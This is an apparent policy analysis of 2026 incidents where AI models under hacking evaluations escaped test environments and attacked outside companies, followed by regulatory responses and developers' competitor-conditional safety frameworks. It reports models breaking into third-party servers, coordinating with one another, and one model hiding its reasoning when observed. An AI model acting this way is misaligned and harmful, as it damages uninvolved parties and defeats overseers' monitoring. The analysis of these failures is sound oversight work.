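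Anthropic accepted that it could have prevented the incidents. Either Anthropic or its partner could have checked the environment for routes to the internet, watched the runs live, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. In its instructions, Anthropic had also told Claude that it had no internet access, without setting any limits on where it could look. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good attitude to repairs, but by writing "as if" Anthropic stopped short of accepting all the blame, and in the same report it attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner.

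The fourth incident makes Anthropic's own failure look worse, because the company had a record of a January break-in and did not find it until August. If someone had read that transcript at the time and told Irregular, the firm might have closed the connection before the incidents in April and later, and possibly before those at Meta and OpenAI. A regular way to share such warnings across the industry might have prevented most of the summer's break-ins, but only if Anthropic had noticed the first one.

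Developers are also responsible for how their models behave once the models find an open connection. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It later withdrew this view after finding that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had pursued the task recklessly. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

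The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the affair as a problem in the testing supply chain rather than four separate failures by models. The supply chain explains how the models got online, but not why some were more willing than others to attack strangers once there. Only the developers could have changed how willing the models were.

Either Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented Anthropic's incidents by checking Irregular's work. Each therefore deserves substantial blame, and the other's failure reduces it only slightly. This judgment doesn't require a precise division of fault.

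### OpenAI's own environment

No outside testing firm could be blamed for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the test itself, in an environment it had tried to seal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

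OpenAI had sealed its environment better than Irregular had, but it also had far more warning than Anthropic did. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams had seen models communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was. They made some repairs, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate.

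OpenAI had also left some of its safeguards out of these tests. It had a good reason to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to hack, since they would have hidden the ability it was trying to measure. There was much less reason to leave out the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, because they would not have interfered with the measurement. OpenAI was already using such monitors for many of its training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, although it improved that system after learning what had happened.

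The test itself probably contributed as well. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the attack. The models looked elsewhere for answers to problems that may have had no solution, instead of giving up.

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It also called the incident a warning for the whole world and said that other companies' models would soon be capable of the same things. That prediction is probably true, and it gives other developers a good reason to prepare. It doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the signs in May, because no competitor's conduct had made them harder to read.

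It is a mistake to treat the summer's incidents as one industry-wide failure. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* makes the same point about their technical causes, which were quite different. Merging the cases would make OpenAI's months of missed warnings look like a common misconfiguration, and it would be unfair to Anthropic and Meta, whose models did not break out of anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was similarly cautious after the first two disclosures, writing that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

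### Who can still plead ignorance?

A company that ignores a danger is harder to excuse once the danger is no longer hypothetical. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who argues that only the first organisation could say it did not know its models might behave like this.

The argument depends on when each company learned of the danger, which doesn't neatly match the order of their press releases. OpenAI was the first developer to disclose a break-in, but it can't easily claim the ignorance that Kajunju allows the first organisation, since one of its teams had seen models get online in May. Anthropic's earliest break-in came months before, when nobody had published anything similar, and most of the others at Irregular had probably also happened by the time of OpenAI's disclosure.

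The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the clearest public warning, because it began a series of hacking tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. It deliberately gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but did not tell them exactly which uses were allowed. In 19 cases models went beyond what the institute had intended, and two of these cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute was monitoring the tests, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It says that no harm resulted. It also published the number of incidents and the models involved, which Irregular had not done.

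American hacking law generally requires intent, which is more than knowing that something might happen. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI's reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee did what the reports describe or asked the models to do it. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the main hacking statute as it stands. Kajunju's argument would probably be more useful in a negligence claim, or to a regulator that does not have to prove intent.

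### What regulators have done so far

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent formal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. The demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. They cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The commission also intends to question senior executives under oath and later send further demands to other organisations.

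The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable for what their AI agents do. Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that in September he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that the records of recent incidents showed AI systems following their instructions.

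This is too simple as a description of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told its models to solve a test, and nobody told them to attack another company. But Ferguson does not need this claim to reach his conclusion. If a quarry's explosives throw rocks into the house next door, the quarry has to pay for the damage even though nobody aimed the rocks. OpenAI chose to run the test and decided which safeguards to leave out.

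Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes how much Ferguson's position has changed. Two years earlier, as an ordinary commissioner, he had opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have posted the fake reviews, whereas in the tests of 2026 the developers were using the models themselves. Ferguson still thinks existing law should come first. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the commission could also enforce the commitments leading developers made at the White House in September.

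European inquiries have concentrated on the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though this could be delayed until January. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that it received them on 24 November. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. The companies may be able to rely on the EU AI Act's research exemption, but the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during that research.

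Both regulators are asking what Anthropic and OpenAI each did, so neither company can answer by pointing to the other. Reports of the two inquiries name neither Meta nor Irregular, although Meta's model broke into a company during one of Irregular's tests and Irregular built the test environments. Irregular may still receive a demand. The American inquiry reportedly extends to METR, which was investigating the incidents and had not caused them.

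There are good reasons to start with Anthropic and OpenAI, since they had more incidents and OpenAI had the most serious one. But they also published far more about their failures than Irregular did, and Anthropic looked for break-ins that its victims had not noticed. If regulators pursue mainly the companies that confess, others will learn to search less thoroughly. As a remedy, Ferguson has suggested treating a developer's silence about a break-in like a company's failure to disclose a data breach, which would make saying nothing a risk too.

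### Rules for the next test

Before the summer, developers had little detailed guidance on how to test a model that might attack third parties. Outside evaluators had no uniform rules for their work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they also depended on the companies they were assessing. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that a company could follow every existing best practice and still probably need new ones. That is a fair comment on OpenAI's test, in which the models found previously unknown flaws, but not on Irregular's open connection, because general cybersecurity standards already covered sealing networks.

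Anthropic wrote its own rules first. In August it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a list of practices, which it also follows. The evaluation environment should be offline by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins. They should confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what it must not touch, and monitor each run as it happens. Verifying that the environment was offline would very probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. OpenAI might have benefited from confirming that tasks had solutions, since its problems arose mainly when models were given tasks they could not solve.

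A developer can impose such rules on its suppliers, but not on its competitors. OpenAI promised to bring together other developers, evaluators and government institutes to agree on shared practices. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and announced a white paper on standards, but gave no date for it. SC Media's columnist proposed that testing contracts require a record of which version of an environment each test used and who approved it. With that record, a customer could check months later whether a newly discovered fault had affected its tests. Anthropic had to search 141,006 runs to answer that question in July, and it still missed one.

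On 16 October, three US government agencies published the first guidance to address the whole industry. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that developers let models reach only approved parts of a network, through a monitored gateway, and test these controls before relying on them. Developers should also have a policy for shutting models down when something goes wrong, and restart them only after confirming that the controls work and senior leaders accept the risk. They should report incidents and near-misses to the government, and to the public where appropriate.

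Some of this was already standard advice for any company with a computer network. The main change is that a developer can no longer say nobody had told AI companies in particular to do it. OpenAI's experience also suggests that the later practices matter at least as much as the first. It had already restricted what its models could reach, and they got out anyway. A firm rule about when to stop might have made more difference, since OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding what had gone wrong. Under its stricter new internal rule, staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

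The federal practices cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and undermines its operator's controls. These include the attack on Hugging Face and probably the break-ins at Irregular, although a developer might argue that a model was following instructions when it attacked a company with the right name. The practices do not cover accidental training on the chain of thought, because that is the developer's mistake, not the agent's. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built safeguards against repeating that mistake, but the guidance gives other developers no reason to do the same.

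## What may a developer do when its competitors do less?

Most of the precautions in the federal guidance on testing would take a developer days. Other precautions could take months or cause the developer to lose its place in the industry, and a developer considering one of those has to ask how its competitors would respond. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on their response.

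Suppose each of five developers runs an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster this year. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster. That chance changes if any developer stops or becomes more or less careful.

| What the developers do | Calculation | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All five carry on at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |
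| One stops and the others stay at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% |
| One stops and the others rise to 1.3% | 1 − 0.987⁴ | 5.1% |
| One cuts its risk to 0.2% and the others stay at 1% | 1 − 0.998 × 0.99⁴ | 4.1% |
| All five cut their risk to 0.2% | 1 − 0.998⁵ | 1.0% |

If one developer stops and nobody else changes, everyone is safer. The benefit disappears if the risk from each of the other four rises by about a quarter, to about 1.25%, and if it rises further, the developer would have done better to continue. The risk could rise that much if customers and researchers moved to companies in more of a hurry, or if the developer that stopped had been showing the others how to be careful. But that is a large effect for one company's absence to have on four others at once, and a developer that relies on it to justify continuing should be able to explain how it would happen.

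Arguments about stopping also tend to omit a middle course, in which a developer continues but cuts its own risk to 0.2%. This achieves 80% of the risk reduction that stopping would, and the developer may keep most of its customers. But no developer acting alone can bring the total risk close to the 1.0% that all five could reach together.

The calculation treats the five developers as equally careful. If the developer that stops had a risk of only 0.5%, the total would start at 4.4%, and the risk from each of the other four would need to rise only to about 1.12% to cancel the benefit. An unusually safe developer therefore has a better argument for continuing, but most developers probably believe they are unusually safe.

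The risks are also unlikely to be independent. Three developers relied on the same supplier's faulty test environments in 2026, and companies that train similar models in similar ways could all miss the same flaw. If the five developers could only fail together, the total risk would be 1% rather than 4.9%, and one developer's departure would not reduce it.

How much risk a developer adds when its rivals are less careful depends heavily on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so once a rival has released such a model without filters, a second one may add almost no risk. Loss of control is different, because every additional model that might escape is another chance of an escape, whatever rivals have already released. In that case, a developer's model can add nearly as much risk as it would if it were the only one.

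Rivals would not necessarily respond by taking more risks. With one fewer competitor, they might feel less pressure, and if each one's risk fell to 0.9%, the total would drop to 3.6%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the companies best placed to estimate them have a large stake in the result.

### What Anthropic will do alone

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

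The promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version broadened the exception. Anthropic might relax its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

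Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned this exception into the main principle. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the case in which one developer stops and the others rise to 1.3%. Anthropic describes how it might happen but does not estimate its likelihood or the size of the effect, and it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

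The policy sets out the two levels of ambition in a three-column table. The left column lists dangerous abilities, the middle column summarises Anthropic's own plans, and the right column gives its recommendations for every frontier developer. One row covers AI systems that could do the work of large teams of leading researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic's plans for that row are mostly activities. It will pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, and test Claude's behaviour systematically. It will also try to break its own safeguards, until its staff find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will publish reports on all this work, and at least one independent expert will review them.

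The recommendations in the right column specify results. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, not even a team backed by a leading state or the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive. The models should also be unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic thinks this would take security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

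Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and still be unable to make the argument that it thinks every developer should have to make. Its plans are closer to its recommendations for less advanced dangers. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation continuously for models that might help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risk. Its plans fall furthest short of its recommendations where it has the most to lose by acting alone, and the danger is probably greatest there too.

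In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic accepts some conditions on going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk from other developers, it must report publicly how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the report.

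These conditions make the excuse harder to use, which is good. But Anthropic itself decides whether the overall risk is high and how large a role the argument played. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the same policy contains the commitments that bind Anthropic only if its competitors are in a certain position. The two strongest apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research.

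If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

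The appendix requires no delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors, and three have excellent safeguards but one does not. The promise to match them lapses, because not *all* of them are careful. Anthropic objected that pausing would let the least careful developers set the pace, yet under this clause the least careful competitor determines whether Anthropic has to wait.

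That is a poor reason to give up the benefits of restraint. If four of the five developers in the table cut their risk to 0.2% and the fifth stays at 1%, the total is 1.8%, much closer to the 1.0% if all five cut their risk than to the 4.9% if none do. But if all five had adopted Anthropic's clause, one careless company would release the other four from their promises. A clause that took effect when most competitors had strong safeguards would be much harder for one company to cancel. It would still need an exception for a careless company so far ahead that the others' restraint achieved nothing.

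There is still a good argument for making some promises conditional. A developer that promises to stop whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to stop, and may even lose customers to them. If it promises to stop when they do, they have something to gain by stopping, as long as they can check that it would keep its word. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its situations applies. In their July letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, developers' employees requested tools for pacing the whole frontier. Such tools would make conditional promises far more useful.

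Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Most of the revisions since February have been to definitions and procedures. These include more than one redefinition of the threshold for automated research, which changed when Anthropic's strongest promises about competitors begin to apply. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress from the fastest sustained level before AI contributed much.

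Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, citing a METR investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This difference hardly matters for the promise about being in the lead, because that promise also covers a model Anthropic will imminently develop.

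Even so, the appendix seems to have required no delay in the autumn of 2026. By Amodei's own account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody would soon catch up. It also could not easily argue that all its competitors had catastrophic risk under control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company a grade above C- for how well it prepares for existential risks.

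Anthropic may soon add to these rules. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap sets January 15, 2027 as the date for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go and which models are too dangerous to release.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI wrote a clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

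The clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The paraphrase is unfair to OpenAI because it leaves out all four conditions. The framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

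OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy because it applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise because it expected competitors to be careless. But OpenAI's clause only lets it do less when a rival does less, while Anthropic's appendix also commits it, at least on paper, to do more when its rivals do more.

A developer that only has to stay more protective than the offender could still relax its safeguards a lot. Suppose one of the five developers releases a model with a 3% risk, which brings the total to 6.8%. If the other four all relaxed to just below 3%, the total would reach about 14%, even though each was still more careful than the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI considers how the others will respond. If it counted only its own change, it would find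 an increase of about two percentage points, and so would each of the others.

The clause is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control, because OpenAI's monitors are no less useful when a rival monitors its model badly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The February 2025 version also said that DeepMind's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

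DeepMind is right about some safeguards. Protecting a model from thieves achieves little if they can steal an equally dangerous one from another developer. But in its warning, DeepMind neither says what event would release it from its plans nor commits to telling anyone if it changes them. OpenAI's conditions are better in this respect because an outsider could at least notice if OpenAI broke them.

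### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The idea of including an escape clause in a safety framework dates back to the first frameworks. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that a developer might continue past its own limits if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, such as campaigning for regulation. The developer should then tell the public, its employees, its board and the authorities explicitly that developers, including itself, were running an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. METR wanted this admission to bring immediate and very serious attention from regulators.

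Anthropic's new policy meets some of METR's conditions. In it, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from others, and to describing its efforts to get governments to act. But METR's clause was meant for use only once the danger had arrived and the alternatives had failed. Anthropic withdrew its promise in advance, while stating that the situation that would justify withdrawing it had not arisen. It could have kept the promise and added METR's conditions to it.

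Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change and defended it in his own name. He thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to commitments it could not later abandon.

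One argument on his side is that a company that promises to stop at a threshold has a reason to decide that it has not reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. There is no evidence that the judgement was dishonest. But people are not in a good position to make subjective assessments when they know that a particular answer would halt their company's main project. It is easier for them to be honest if crossing a threshold leads to a candid report rather than a halt.

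*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously accepts this reasoning. GovAI would rather companies be honest about their constraints than retain commitments they will not follow in practice. It values the new roadmaps and risk reports, although these still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything in return.

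The most thorough critic is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but insists that it broke them. He argues that people had relied on those promises, and that the change will make it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic and for developers and governments to coordinate. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

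Amodei has since provided some evidence of that reliance. In his November essay he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Some of them presumably had the promise to pause in mind. A company that attracts staff with a promise owes them more than a clause in the small print allowing it to amend that promise, especially if, as Karnofsky concedes, people could easily mistake the promise for something firmer.

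Competition does not explain every change either. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described an earlier case. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would trigger them, by the time it reached the third. It then released a model at the third level without having published those warning signs. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked. Writing the definition would not have slowed Anthropic down for long, so its rivals' behaviour is a weak excuse for not doing it.

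On balance, Anthropic did not violate the text of its policy, since the text allowed for changes and Anthropic announced this one openly. But it disappointed expectations that it had encouraged and benefited from. Its explanation justifies making the promise conditional, but not letting one careless rival cancel it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approach dangerous limits, and some of them cite competitors as the reason. The reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". When companies justify weaker pledges by citing one another, each has helped create the situation it cites.

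### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment. Amodei (2026) describes the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes legislation, and writes that no incident prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

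Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that are harder to steal from, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable models. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

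Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in such a close race, and nothing in Appendix A seems to have required it. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic did so in this case. This weakens the claim that competition keeps a developer from acting alone, at least for delays of this length.

The stock market reaction is little help in estimating the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the company had been listed for only eleven days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, also points out that a major index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

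The same post objects, more seriously, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. The author accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to settle this if the company lets them publish the dates.

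In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The main reason for the small effect is presumably that research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods and recover most of the lost time.

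The 14-day wait does better in the same model, because it limits the use of AI to speed up AI research. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the rapid acceleration that the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain.

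The estimate of two or three days measures only part of what the delay was meant to achieve. Anthropic also wanted to make this particular model safer and harder to steal. In the terms of the earlier table, it was trying to cut its own risk below 1% rather than stop, and a developer can reduce its own risk without slowing the industry at all. The estimate is a much stronger objection to the idea that voluntary delays like this one will give society time to prepare.

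Eli Lifland and his colleagues would go much further than Amodei, who thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. They think that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, which would probably take an international agreement because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. So even people who want a pause make their plans depend partly on what competitors do, though unlike the developers, they would stop first and resume only if negotiation failed.

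Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's position by arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a mistake, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the difference between the two figures, and a company is a poor judge of how much safer it is than its rivals. The example also leaves out the possibility that the company could raise both figures by persuading everyone to slow down.

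### Did rivals follow?

Amodei responds to that last point by arguing that Anthropic raises standards by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his essay, he says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

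The mechanism is believable, but Amodei is reporting his own experience and does not name the practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects some candidates mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that the company's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei himself says a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully, which somewhat weakens the case for staying at the front.

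OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators is the clearest recent sign of imitation. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since followed through with "at least some form" of embedded evaluators.

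OpenAI also showed restraint, and did so before Anthropic announced its delay. According to 80,000 Hours, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If one company was following the other's example on delays, Anthropic was probably following OpenAI.

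The Astra episode also shows how limited such restraint can be. Outside testers found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

No other leading developer had announced a matching delay by early December, though they had had less than a week to respond. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits together, which differs from accepting a limit alone. So far, the practice that has spread from Anthropic to its main rival is giving outside evaluators access, which reduces a developer's privacy somewhat but takes very little time.

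## Which shared standards have been set for frontier AI, and what do they require?

Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators voluntarily, and either could stop doing so. A shared standard should be harder to abandon, because it covers all companies of a given type and a regulator sometimes enforces it. The table lists the main shared standards for frontier AI, and the last two are still only plans.

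| Standard and date | Who is bound | What is required | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first | Test models before release, protect model weights, report publicly on new models | Nobody | No penalty |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework with limits on risk, and hold back any model that cannot stay within them | Nobody | No penalty |
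| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | The act binds developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU; the code binds those that sign it | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on access to the EU market |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Frontier developers, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
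| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Auditors that each company chooses | No penalty |
| Federal incident practices, October 2026 | Nobody, though they address all developers | Ten practices for incidents during training and testing | Nobody | No penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
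| Illinois's SB 315, January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors and the state | Penalties under state law |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned for early 2027 | Probably its members | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | The authority | Undecided |
| Shared limits on capability, proposed November 2026 | Developers that agree to them | Stay below each limit until safeguards are good enough | Undecided | Undecided |

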